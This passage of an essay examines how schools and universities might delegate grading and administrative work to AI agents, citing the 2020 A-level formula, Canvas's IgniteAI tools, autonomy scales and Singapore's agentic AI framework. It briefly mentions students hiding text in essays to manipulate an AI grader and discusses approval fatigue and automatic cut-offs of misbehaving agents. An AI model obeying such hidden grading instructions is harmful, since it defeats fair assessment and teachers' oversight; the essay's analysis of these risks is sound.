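Two tired markers will usually make different mistakes, whereas a single system can make the same mistake about every student. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton, who argues that the public tolerates random marking errors better than systematic ones. Systematic errors look like prejudice rather than bad luck, and exams exist partly to prevent prejudice.

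England found out how strongly people react in August 2020. The pandemic had cancelled that summer's A-levels, the exams that largely determine entry to English universities. Schools sent in the grade that each student would most likely have achieved, together with a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual, expecting teachers to be generous, used a statistical formula to work out how many of each grade a school should receive. In simplified form it was:

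P = C + r(q − p)

Here P is the share of a school's students who should get a particular grade in a subject, and C is the share who got it in recent years. The term q is the share that a national model predicted for the 2020 class from its earlier exam results, p is the equivalent prediction for the school's past students, and r is the proportion of the 2020 class whose earlier results were available. If the new class had the same earlier results as its predecessors, q equalled p and the school received its old distribution of grades. The exam boards then assigned the grades in rank order.

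For large classes, this calculation did not use the teachers' grades. A gifted student at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade was unlikely to receive it, however certain her teachers were. Very small classes had too few past results to go by, so their students received the grades their teachers had given. Private schools have more small classes, so they benefited more often.

Results came out on 13 August. The formula had lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' grades in England, 35.6 percent by one grade and the rest by two or three. Students protested, and some had already lost university places. On 17 August Ofqual and the government withdrew the calculated grades. Each student then received the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher.

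Officials approved the formula for the whole country after a public consultation, but nobody with the power to change a grade looked at each student's case before the results went out. Although the formula was neither a language model nor an agent, its use shows why "a person decides" has to mean that someone with the power to change the result reviews each case before it takes effect.

The replacement also had a systematic error. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two fifths, because teachers across the country had erred in the same direction. Errors in human judgement do not necessarily cancel out. The case against a single system is also weaker if reviewers can spot its pattern of errors and correct it centrally, which is much harder to do with thousands of teachers. But a teacher checking an AI system's marks for one class of 30 would struggle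 to notice that it undermarks work in a particular dialect everywhere, so someone has to review the results as a whole.

### Work that loses its point when someone else does it

Most administrative work is valuable for what it produces. If an agent produces a correct timetable, nobody loses anything by not making it by hand. Coursework is different. Bauckham argues in *We all must do more to prevent AI coursework cheating* that when AI does the thinking, the student does not learn and the grade becomes meaningless.

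Because of the second reason, the student cannot solve the problem by taking responsibility. Someone who delegates normally lets another person act in their name and remains answerable for the result. A student could instruct an agent carefully, check its essay and accept the blame for every error, but the essay would still not show whether she can write one. For the same reason, a learner driver cannot send a better driver to take her test. Employers and universities rely on the student's result as evidence of her ability, so her consent is not enough.

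Which tasks students can leave to an agent depends on the ability the assignment tests. A course on using AI for market research can reasonably require students to use an agent, and Ofqual accepts that some qualifications may include AI in what they assess. In a history course that tests the use of sources, an agent can format the bibliography without defeating the purpose of the assignment, but choosing and weighing the sources is the work being tested.

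Teachers' work can also lose its purpose when AI does it. A teacher who reads 30 essays finds out what the class has misunderstood and gives her students a reader to write for. In *The Making of….Statement on AI and Assessment* (2026), the task force behind the MLA's statement fears a "dead classroom" in which students' bots write for their professors' bots. In *Statement on Faculty Use of Artificial Intelligence in Grading and Feedback*, Ramey, Blasberg and colleagues (2026) argue on behalf of the College of the Canyons in California that academic integrity binds instructors as much as students. If these writers are right, the problem extends to drafting, because a teacher who edits an agent's comments may not read the essay closely. People who accept the ban on AI decisions therefore disagree about AI feedback.

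Exam authorities in England are responding by changing the assignments. In November 2026, Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* warned that it was increasingly hard to tell whether unsupervised extended writing was entirely a student's own. Ofqual will propose changes to coursework in A-level history and English. LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face 'life-altering' penalties, Ofqual says* reports that Bauckham's suggestions include closer supervision and linking coursework to a written or spoken exam. It also reports 100 proven cases of plagiarism involving AI in GCSEs, AS and A-levels in summer 2025, up from 85 a year earlier. Such work is hard to detect, so these figures probably reflect detection more than how many students cheated.

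### Calls to keep agents out of student accounts

A stricter version of the position holds that some agents, mainly agentic browsers, should not be logged in at all.

California Virtual Campus supports online teaching in the state's community colleges. Its *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) describes faculty reports that agents were completing quizzes, discussions and assignments in Canvas. The agents appeared to be ordinary browsers such as Chrome, and colleges had no tools that could recognise or block them. The organisation urged Instructure, the maker of Canvas, to build detection and blocking into the platform and to work with AI companies on keeping agents out of parts of it. It advised colleges to stop issuing access tokens to students except when absolutely necessary, and to name AI agents and digital impersonation in their honesty policies. It was wary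 of returning to handwritten or in-person exams because these would be hardest on working adults, disabled students and others who depend on online courses.

In October 2025, the Modern Language Association had similarly called for institutions to have "the ability and option to block agentic AI when needed", as Downes quotes its statement. Two members of the task force that drafted the statement explain their reasons in MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2026). Matthew Kirschenbaum worried that universities were handing core functions to outside suppliers and urged faculty to join the committees that sign technology contracts. Anna Mills, who had tested an agentic browser in Canvas, argued that a student who copies an assignment into a chatbot at least handles the question and the answer, whereas an agent can finish the work without the student knowing what it was about. Mills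 accepted that students would still find ways to cheat, but wanted AI companies to stop making it so easy.

Canvas users have asked for the same thing. In *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, one user proposed blocking every agent that an institution's administrators had not approved, and complained that Instructure had marked an earlier request "Will Not Consider". Renee Carney of Instructure replied that institutions could already restrict students' access tokens, which stops most unauthorised programs that connect from outside. Against agents that work inside a student's browser session, she could offer only lockdown browsers for important exams, better assignment design and talks with AI companies.

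Even an effective block would stop an agent from collecting deadlines or reading a page aloud, as well as from writing an essay. Colleges would need exceptions for disabled students who navigate websites with similar software, and a student could disguise a coursework agent as that software. The case for a general block is strongest during an online test, when an agent has few legitimate uses.

### Where Instructure drew the line on grading

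Published accounts differ on whether Canvas's own agent grades students. The James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching* says the agent lets professors delegate grading. Instructure encouraged this reading with a press release that lists grading among the routine tasks IgniteAI automates. But IgniteAI is the brand name for all of Instructure's AI features, of which the agent is only one. Instructure bars the agent from changing marks in the Gradebook and says the agent will not grade student work.

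A separate feature, Grading Assistance, does suggest grades. Instructure (2026) released it on 18 April, switched off by default. It works inside SpeedGrader, the Canvas screen where instructors mark work. According to Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader*, the instructor opens a submission and clicks a button, and the tool fills in a rating and a comment for each criterion in the assignment's rubric. The instructor can change any of them before submitting the assessment. Students see a label marking the evaluation as AI-assisted.

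Grading Assistance only drafts a grade, and the instructor issues it. Instructure tells instructors that they must review and approve every score and comment. But in the steps it describes, they press the same button whether they have reviewed the draft carefully or barely looked at it.

She has good reason to look, because the tool does not check whether an essay's factual claims are true or its sources credible. An essay built on invented evidence could receive a high draft score. Instructure also acknowledges that the tool has limited defences against attempts to manipulate the grading instructions, which a student might make by hiding text in an essay.

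The agent can still act on grades that it did not set. In Instructure's *Canvas Next/IgniteAI Agent Demo Video*, an employee has it find the students who scored below 70 percent on an assignment, create a remedial version for them and draft a message to each. He calls the repeated approvals in a job with many steps "a lot of babysitting". Instructure was developing a way to approve a whole batch at once, and planned for the agent to pass work to its more specialised tools. If Grading Assistance becomes one of those tools, an instructor could have a whole class's work marked with a one-sentence request. What she has to read before approving would then matter much more than the company's distinction between the two products.

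### Whether a draft already makes the decision

The main objection to this position is that whoever prepares the file shapes the decision. Suppose an agent condenses an application to 200 words and leaves out the sentence in which the applicant explains a bad year. The admissions officer who rejects the applicant still makes the decision, but without seeing a fact that might have changed it. A draft grade may influence the decision even more, because it gives the instructor a number to agree with. Instructure's *Speed Meets Substance* promotes "draft-first grading" as a way to avoid starting from scratch, and Instructure's *How IgniteAI Does More Than Just Save Instructors Time* recommends it to instructors who are worn out by the 25th paper, though tired instructors are also less likely to question the draft.

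Defenders can reply that deans and judges have always worked from files that other people prepared. Whoever writes a draft influences the decision, but the person reading it still decides, as long as they can check the sources behind it and do so when it matters. The comparison is imperfect because a widely used model can mislead thousands of offices, not just the one where a careless clerk works.

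A better reply is to change what the agent drafts and when the person sees it. The agent can link each statement in its summary to the original passage and leave out any recommendation. A teacher can settle on a provisional mark before she sees the software's, so that a disagreement gives her a reason to reread the script. In the uses Ofqual prefers, the examiner marks first and the AI then points out marks that look odd. Instructure's tool instead shows the teacher its rating before she has formed her own.

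This gives up much of the time that drafting was supposed to save, and Williamson acknowledges how hard it is to add human review without losing the gain in efficiency. A teacher with 150 essays might reasonably want the draft first. But if her school allows her two minutes per essay, it has in practice let the software decide, whatever its policy. Only experiments can show how often people who start from a draft still catch its errors.

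## The case for delegating according to stakes and reversibility

Varying an agent's authority with the task is more permissive than reserving every consequential decision for people. The agent may act alone when a mistake would be minor and easy to undo, but it needs a person's approval when a mistake would be serious or lasting. A few decisions stay with people entirely. One reason to delegate this way is that an aid officer who has to approve 200 routine reminders has less time for the one award that looks wrong. The two positions disagree most clearly about actions such as enrolling a student in a half-empty course, which changes her enrollment but can usually be reversed the same afternoon.

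Nate Ober, who works on education technology at Amazon Web Services, described a rough version of this view to the Center for Digital Education. He suggested asking what would happen if an agent were wrong 10 percent of the time. An agent is fine if the result is a slightly worse course suggestion, but not if a student gets the wrong amount of financial aid. The same office can have both kinds of task. At Highline College in Washington state, an automated tracker for financial aid applications cut emails, calls and visits about their status by 75 percent. Telling a student that a form is missing requires far less authority than deciding how much aid she receives.

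### Stakes, reversibility and ease of checking

Ober's question is only about how bad a mistake would be. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in February, adds several other considerations. It borrows ideas from research on human organisations and reports no experiments. It lists eleven characteristics of a task, of which three matter most here. Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences are if it goes wrong. Reversibility is how far someone can undo its effects. Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result.

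An action's stakes don't determine whether it can be reversed. A registrar can quickly correct a final grade, even though the stakes are high, but nobody can unsend a low-stakes email reminding a student about a library book. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an external email as reversible and sending it as irreversible, so an agent might draft freely and still need permission to send.

An action can also become harder to reverse over time. When an agent wrongly drops a student from a course, she can re-enrol at once if her place is still free, but perhaps not the next morning, and almost certainly not after the registration deadline. A university can correct an aid award in October, but by then a student who was told in August that she would get nothing may have gone elsewhere.

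How easily work can be checked should affect how a person divides it. Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if its outcome can be precisely verified. If a task is too subjective or too expensive to check, the delegator should split it into smaller parts until each part can be checked. "Sort out this student's aid" fails that test. An agent could list the missing documents, and an officer could compare the list with the file. The agent could also calculate an estimate from the published formula, and other software could recalculate it. The officer would still decide whether a parent's illness justifies an exception, because there is no such check for that decision.

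### Granting, passing on and withdrawing permission

For routine tasks with low stakes and easily reversed effects, Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions, which agents don't have to request each time. An agent might qualify because it belongs to the institution, holds a current safety certificate or has a good enough record. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant access only when the agent needs it and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. An advising agent could therefore search the catalogue at any time, but would get access to only one student's transcript, for one conversation.

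Agents can also hand work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent pass on only the permissions that the delegated task requires. If the advising agent asks a second agent to look for timetable clashes, the second agent should receive the timetable but not the transcript. Some agents may be able to do a task but not to judge which other agents are trustworthy, and these would need an outside check before passing anything on. Under Singapore's stricter government guidance, discussed below, an agent's authority should generally be non-transferable.

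Permission should also be easy to withdraw. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic cut-offs that cancel the access of an agent and every agent further down the delegation chain when monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour or the agent's record suddenly worsens. If a college found that its advising agent was misreading transfer credits, it could stop the agent at once, but staff would still have to find and correct the enrolments it had already made. If an agent fails partway through a reversible task, the task could be tried again, but a failure in an irreversible, critical task should stop the work or bring in a person.

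Much of the paper concerns open markets in which unfamiliar agents bid for work and post financial bonds. A university that runs a few agents on its own systems needs little of this, but it does need software that can enforce the agents' permissions. Enforcing permissions is a separate problem from deciding what they should be.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have been dividing work between people and machines in this way for decades. In the 1970s, Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the bottom, the person does everything. At the middle levels, the computer suggests an action and either waits for the person's approval or gives them a short time to veto it before acting. At the top, the computer decides and acts without consulting or informing anyone.

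In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A single number for the level of automation is therefore a poor description of a system that does several of these things. An admissions office might fully automate the collection of transcripts, partly automate the conversion of foreign grades and leave the choice of students to people. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do instead of merely replacing them. For instance, an admissions officer who stops reading transcripts may become worse at spotting an odd one.

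*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) adapts the idea to language models and defines five levels by the user's role. The examples below apply these levels to a teacher who wants to help students who missed an assignment catch up.

| User's role | What happens |
|---|---|
| Operator | The teacher plans and directs the work. The agent looks up who missed the assignment when she asks. |
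| Collaborator | They share the work. The agent prepares new deadlines while she writes to the students, and she can take over at any point. |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks her how long the extensions should be and which students need something different. |
| Approver | The agent makes those choices itself and stops only when it is stuck or needs her to sign off a consequential action. |
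| Observer | The agent does everything. She can read its log and shut it down, but cannot otherwise intervene. |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so even a simple agent can run unattended on a narrow task. They suggest the operator role for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and the approver role for work with many low-stakes choices. They think the risks of the observer role usually outweigh its benefits, except where a person's involvement would make the result worse or where the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation.

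A school could therefore use the same agent at different levels for different jobs. Feng and colleagues also propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. Giving the agent a new tool, such as one that can write to a gradebook, could invalidate its certificate.

### What Singapore's framework adds

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched guidance on agents that MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework covers organisations in general, so a university has to adapt its advice.

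The May 2026 revision of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates factors that make a mistake more harmful, such as irreversible actions and access to sensitive data, from those that make one more likely, such as a complex task or exposure to outside systems. It recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. An agent that normally extends two deadlines a week should therefore ask for approval before extending 90, even if it may extend any one of them without asking. Users can also add their own limits, so a cautious student could insist on approving every change to her enrolment.

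IMDA also advises organisations to plan for failures in the approval process. If the responsible person is unreachable, or no policy covers a new kind of action, the software should refuse by default. Organisations should also track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long reviews take, because very few rejections may mean that people are approving without looking, though they may also mean that the agent is very accurate.

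The framework's most concrete example comes from Dayos, a software company that built an agent to handle its own IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was practical. The agent now handles about 60 percent of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 percent, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include changes to security and permissions. Dayos says the switch saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell whether Dayos sorted the requests correctly.

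A university's IT office could use this scheme almost unchanged. Its registrar could use the method but would have more trouble with the scores, because a mistake in a student's record mainly harms someone outside the office.

### When approval is worth its cost

A simple calculation relates stakes, error rates and the quality of review. Let e be the share of an agent's actions that are wrong, L the average loss from a wrong action, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and w the cost of reviewing one action, including any delay.

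Without approval, the expected loss per action is e × L. With approval, the institution pays w every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is w + e × (1 − c) × L. Approval is cheaper when

w + e × (1 − c) × L < e × L

Subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves

e × c × L > w

Approval before action is worthwhile when the loss it prevents exceeds the burden of review. Reversibility usually lowers L, because an error that someone can quickly undo does less harm. Easier checking raises c and lowers w.

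Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* similarly compares the expected values of giving a task to a person and to a machine. Their method counts false alarms as well as missed failures. A reviewer can likewise reject a correct action, so w should include the average loss from such rejections. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents. In place of c, it uses the error rate that remains after review, which also accounts for mistakes the reviewer introduces. Under this rule, no single confidence threshold suits every field of a document, because some mistakes do more harm than others.

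Consider an invented case in which an agent extends students' deadlines at a teacher's request. It gets 2 percent wrong, each error costs $20 in time and trouble, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and each review costs $1. Approval prevents an expected loss of

0.02 × 0.5 × $20 = $0.20

The teacher would spend a dollar to save 20 cents. Even a perfect reviewer would save only 40 cents, so better reviewing could not justify the approval step. The step would be justified if the error rate rose above 10 percent or the average loss rose above $100. The loss could be that high if the extension lets a student see the answers before handing in her work.

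Now suppose, in a second invented case, that an agent sets financial aid awards with the same error rate and an equally good reviewer. An error costs $5,000 and a review costs $10. Approval prevents an expected loss of

0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $50

It is worth five times its cost. But this result depends on the reviewer, as the expected cost per award shows.

| Share of errors caught (c) | Without approval | With approval |
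|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $100 | $60 |
| 20 percent | $100 | $90 |
| 10 percent | $100 | $100 |
| 5 percent | $100 | $105 |

Below 10 percent, approval costs more than it saves. But the rule compares only two ways of using the agent, so it can't establish that the agent should set awards alone. Suppose an officer could do the whole job for $25 with an error rate of 1 percent. The expected cost would be $25 + 0.01 × $5,000, or $75. That is more than the expected cost of using the agent with a reviewer who catches half of its errors, but less than the cost with one who catches a fifth. When review is poor and the stakes are high, it may be better to have an officer do the task instead of the agent.

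The value of c can also change. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without much thought, and they recommend saving the demanding checks for critical or uncertain cases. If a stream of trivial requests reduced the aid officer's catch rate from 50 to 40 percent, the expected loss on each award would rise by $10. Letting harmless actions proceed without approval can therefore make the approval of serious ones more effective, a benefit that advocates of the cautious position tend to overlook.

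*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the effect of weaker reviewers in the main US food-assistance programme, where software flags likely payment errors and people try to correct them. When reviewers corrected 60 percent of flagged errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that met the accuracy target fell from 21 to 17, or from 27 to 24 if staff also reviewed cases that the software had not flagged. The failed corrections still took up staff time, much as w stays the same when c falls.

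A college can estimate w from salaries and, more roughly, L from past complaints and appeals. Measuring e and c takes more effort because someone must carefully recheck a sample of actions, including some that both the agent and the reviewer thought were correct.

### How the position would sort educational tasks

The ratings below are rough judgements, and local rules could change them. They apply only to an agent that has performed well in tests on the task.

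| Action | Stakes | Reversibility | Ease of checking | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the course catalogue | Low | Nothing to undo | Easy | Standing permission |
| Read a student's transcript to answer her question | Moderate | A disclosure is permanent | Easy, from an access log | Her record only, for one conversation |
| Remind a class of a deadline | Low | A correction can follow | Easy | Standing permission, with a cap on messages |
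| Extend one deadline within the teacher's policy | Low | Easy until the old deadline passes | Easy | Act alone and log the change |
| Enrol a student in a course with free places | Moderate | Easy until registration closes | Easy | Act once she confirms |
| Drop a course | Moderate to high | She may lose her place | Moderate, since effects on aid are easy to miss | Her approval, and an adviser's if her aid would change |
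| Enter marks from a fixed answer key | Moderate | Easy until students see them | Easy | Enter them, but a teacher releases them |
| Change a final grade | High | Transcripts may already have gone out | Moderate | Prepare the change for the teacher and registrar to approve |
| Set a financial aid award | High | She may already have made plans | Moderate | Calculate it for an officer to approve |
| Expel a student | Very high | An appeal cannot restore lost time | Hard, with disputed facts | Collect documents only |

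The cautious position would give much the same answers in the last three rows. The disagreement is mainly about the middle rows, especially whether a student's own confirmation is enough when an action changes her place in a course. It often is when she enrols, because she knows which course she wants. Confirmation protects her less when she drops a course, because she may overlook the effect on her financial aid.

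### Rights and prices

The calculation treats everything as tradable, including things that people do not normally think an institution may trade away. A disabled student is still entitled to support when assessing her needs is expensive, and a student accused of cheating is still entitled to a fair hearing even if the university finds that hearings cost more than the wrongful findings they prevent. Someone could keep raising L until the formula gave the right answer, but they would then be choosing the answer first and fitting the formula to it.

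Tomašev and colleagues offer a partial answer in what they call safety floors, which are compulsory checks for certain kinds of task, such as handling health data, even when skipping them would be more efficient. A university could set a similar rule for discipline, disability support and child protection, and use the calculation only for everything else. This is a sensible solution, but it relies on reasoning from the cautious position, because the calculation doesn't include the reasons for having a person hear a misconduct case, such as the student's ability to question the evidence and get an answer.

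The formula has a related problem even where a price seems reasonable, because the university pays for the review while the student bears most of the loss. An office with a tight budget will notice every $10 review but may never hear about the student who left because her award was wrong, so it has a reason to set L too low even if nobody intends to cheat. Losing $500 for a month may also be a nuisance to one student and force another to leave, a difference that an average hides. If the university uses a single figure, it should at least base it on students who would find the loss hard to absorb.

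### Small actions in large numbers

An agent that makes only small, reversible changes may make thousands of them. Suppose the agent in the first invented case extends 10,000 deadlines in a year and gets 200 wrong, at a total cost of $4,000. Requiring approval for all 10,000 would cost $10,000 and prevent only $2,000 of that loss. A large number of changes doesn't by itself change whether approval is worthwhile, because it multiplies the cost of approval and the loss prevented equally.

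The rule for requiring approval should use the error rate for the whole job rather than for a single tool call, because the chance of an error grows with each step. If each step has a 2 percent chance of going wrong, and the steps fail independently, a ten-step job has about an 18 percent chance of containing an error. At that rate, a $1 approval for the whole job would be worthwhile even if an error cost only $20.

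*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this effect by making each unreviewed action more harmful as the agent takes a larger share of its actions without review. With w again as the cost of a review, h as the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β as the rate at which errors spread, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is

a = (w − h) / (2βh)

when that value lies between 0 and 1. In one example, the harm from each action is only a third of the cost of reviewing it, yet the cheapest policy is still to review about a fifth of the actions. The model assumes that review removes all the harm, so the exact share means little. But it does explain why an institution might check some deadline extensions even though checking every one would waste money.

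An agent might also split a large change into small ones. If it may adjust aid by up to $500 without approval, ten adjustments could add up to $5,000. This could happen unintentionally if the agent handles ten documents one at a time. Limits on the total change per student and per day would prevent this, and a change to a whole class should count as one large action.

### Who decides what counts as low stakes

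Wrongly classing a task as low-stakes is worse than an ordinary mistake because it removes the check that might have caught the error. Feng and colleagues list recognising consequential actions as an open problem. For example, reminding a student about a missed appointment looks routine, but the message could reveal a counselling appointment to the student's family if it names the service and goes to a shared address.

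Even classifying actions by reversibility alone is difficult. Shaad Sufi, a co-author of *Can You Undo It?* (2026), reviewed a draft list that sorted agents' tools into five classes. Of the 148 tools he rated, he put 75 in the same class as the draft, 67 in a higher class and six in a lower one. Sufi approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had suggested them, and no second person rated the tools independently, so these figures don't measure accuracy. Some of the suggestions were wrong. For example, the AI system put a browser's search function in the lowest class because it had missed an option for naming an output file.

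*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a safer way to sort actions, in which the software blocks those on a forbidden list, allows those on an approved list and sends the rest to a person. An action that nobody anticipated is then delayed instead of going through unchecked. However, the lists need upkeep, which becomes a burden when the categories are very fine. Broad categories are easier to maintain but delay harmless actions.

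Students and the staff who run these processes should both help write the lists. Staff know, for example, that one college releases quiz answers at midnight or that another reassigns empty places within an hour, and students know how a mistake would affect them. The software supplier is poorly placed to decide which list an action belongs on because it does not know such details. The agent should not decide either, since it would then be setting the limits of its own authority. Staff and students should review the lists whenever a deadline, a fee rule or a connected tool changes.

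## The case for broad delegation with review after action

The most permissive of the three positions lets agents complete any administrative task that staff have not reserved for themselves. People write the rules, handle the cases agents cannot settle, and audit a sample of the agents' work afterwards. Sorting tasks by stakes and reversibility would treat deadline reminders in much the same way, but the two positions differ on work such as admitting students or recording transfer credit. For that work, advocates of broad delegation expect a slow, overworked office to do more harm than an agent whose mistakes someone corrects later.

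Edith Cowan University in Australia is moving in this direction. It handles about 70,000 admissions applications a year, and its AI system compares each applicant's documents with the entry requirements and recommends an outcome. In iTnews' *Edith Cowan University is building AI into its admissions process*, Peter Corbett, the director of student administration, says the university is "reasonably confident we don't need a human-in-the-loop every time". He wants the system to make automatic offers and experienced assessors to handle uncertain or complex applications. In *AI-Supported Credit Mobility*, Kilgore and Boeding (2025) found that a few US colleges already let AI decide, without human involvement, whether another college's course is equivalent to one of their own.

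### Delay, staffing and approval

A late answer can hurt a student as much as a wrong one. A transfer student who has not heard which of her credits count must still choose next term's courses, and she may pay to repeat one she has already passed. *Marcel* (2025), which introduces a chatbot for prospective students, attributes such delays to support services that grow more slowly than the degree programmes they serve. At worst, these delays cause applications to fail.

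Universities lose students this way too. Marla Kay Workman, who directs international enrolment at the Illinois Institute of Technology, says in Quantiphi's *Modernizing transcript processing with QDox for higher education* that the share of applicants who enrol drops significantly once they wait more than 30 days for a decision. Waiting may not explain the whole drop, because applicants with complicated records probably wait longest and may have been less likely to enrol anyway.

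Approving every step would bring back much of the delay. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of Edith Cowan's applications, the approvals would take more than 5,800 hours a year, which is over three people's full-time work. They might also achieve little. In EDUCAUSE's *4 Ways Agentic AI Will Reshape Higher Ed Work*, Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes a reviewer who sees about seven good proposals in a row and then starts clicking "approve" with little attention. The university can then tell its board that a human is in the loop when in practice there isn't one. Under the review-cost rule, this kind of approval is hardly worth the reviewer's time.

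### How far people disagree on the same work

Human decisions also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the student. Juan Espinoza, who oversees enrolment at Virginia Tech, says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026) that "the AI does not get tired." Two people used to score each of the four short essays in an application there. In autumn 2025 an AI model replaced one of the two scorers, and Virginia Tech (2025) gives speed and consistency among its reasons.

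Exam marking shows how large these differences can be. *Marking consistency metrics*, by the regulator Ofqual, compared examiners' marks with "definitive" marks that senior examiners had already agreed for the same answers. It then estimated the probability that a student would receive the definitive grade for a whole qualification, which was 0.96 for one in mathematics and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Ofqual cautions that some answers may deserve more than one legitimate mark, so not every difference is an error. Tes, an education magazine, reported that the probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in all the qualifications examined.

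When schools challenged results from the summer 2025 exams, reviewers found marking errors in 198,880 of the 513,045 exam components they rechecked, or 38.8 percent, according to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* Schools presumably ask for a review mainly when a mark looks wrong, so the rate across all exams should be lower.

This evidence supports broad delegation less than it first appears to. Markers disagree most about essays, but most administrative work is more like marking mathematics, with a rule to apply and usually a right answer. Ofqual did not measure how often two registrars reach different decisions on the same transcript. A consistent system can also repeat one mistake in every case, as England's A-level formula did in 2020.

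### The Illinois and Highline results

Two colleges have reported large gains from automating this kind of work. The Illinois Institute of Technology cut transcript processing from about a month to one day, according to the Center for Digital Education. Its software reads the documents, converts foreign grades and passes the data to faculty and admissions readers, who make the decisions. The published accounts include no error rates before or after the change.

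The tracker that cut enquiries about financial aid applications at Highline College by 75 percent came from a joint project with Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Making financial aid simple for students and staff* reports that the office had been handling 250 to 300 contacts a week and that the time to process a federal aid form fell by half from 120 days. But the tracker only shows students the status of their application and explains it, so any faster processing must have come from staff spending less time on the phone or from other causes. The college had recently replaced its student information system, lost staff and come through the pandemic, so processing times may partly have been returning to normal.

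The office still had problems after the improvement. In November 2025 the college's student newspaper reported that many students had waited nearly three weeks for a reply from the office, where around a dozen employees handle aid for thousands of students. According to ThunderWord's *Financial Aid commits to immediate action* (2025), the director promised to answer within three business days.

Both systems date from 2023 and automate a fixed process. They support the argument that delay is worth reducing, but they are not evidence about today's agents, which choose their own steps.

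### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best-designed recent study, *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence* (Mata, Russell and Page, 2026), tested a simpler technology, a chatbot that sends text messages. It followed students at California State University, Northridge, for four years. The university randomly assigned about 4,361 students to receive the chatbot's messages along with the usual university communications, and another 4,347 to receive only the usual ones. The messages made students more likely to complete urgent administrative tasks required to stay enrolled, but had no detectable effect on grades or on whether students stayed at the university.

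The chatbot matches each question to a bank of prepared answers rather than generating text, and it passes the question to staff when it is unlikely to answer correctly. The trial therefore supports automated reminders and hand-offs, but it did not test an agent that changes records. It also gives advocates reason to be modest about what faster administration can do for students.

Evidence on systems that handle records is much weaker. Kilgore and Boeding's survey for the American registrars' association drew 119 replies, a response rate of 6 percent. Only 17 institutions used AI for transfer credit. Of the 11 that rated its effect on speed, eight reported a significant improvement, and nine of 11 reported more accurate evaluations. Kilgore and Boeding relied on respondents' impressions and did not check any decisions.

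*Advancing credit mobility through stakeholder-informed AI design and adoption* (Kwak, Adelkar and Pardos, 2026) describes work with the State University of New York on software that suggests which courses match. It projects a twelvefold increase in valid opportunities to transfer credit, based on a survey in which faculty and staff would have adopted 61 percent of suggestions on average. The survey is also a reason not to accept suggestions automatically, since people who know the courses would not have adopted about four in ten.

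Colleges' own figures mostly measure speed. Virginia Tech expected to save at least 8,000 hours of reading a year and send out decisions a month earlier, according to Fortune (2025). CollegeVine's *Molloy Case Study 2026* (2026) reports that Molloy University's agent processed 55 percent of transcripts automatically. The University of British Columbia, where staff edit AI-drafted replies, planned to judge its system by cases closed, time saved and staff satisfaction, according to its *Exploring Salesforce AI in Undergrad Admissions* (2025). None of those three measures directly tests whether students get correct answers.

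Many of these numbers come from companies with something to sell. CollegeVine supplies Molloy's agent, Quantiphi supplied the Illinois software, and Corbett was speaking at an event run by Databricks, whose technology Edith Cowan uses. Hyland's *As Higher Ed Faces an Enrollment Cliff, Transfer Students Are One Answer* (2026), which warns that slow transcript reviews lose students, is a press release for a product that speeds them up. GPRS's *Graduate Enrollment Enters the AI Operationalization Era* (2026) announces a shift to "autonomous AI" based on eight universities it does not name, and gives no measured outcomes. These companies choose which customers to publicise and have little reason to look for students whose cases their products got wrong, though delay may be just as harmful as they claim.

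Some universities use AI to speed up their work while leaving decisions to staff. Syracuse University, for example, is introducing AI for the first review of applicants' transcripts, but its staff will still make every admissions decision, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*.

### What experienced users of coding agents do

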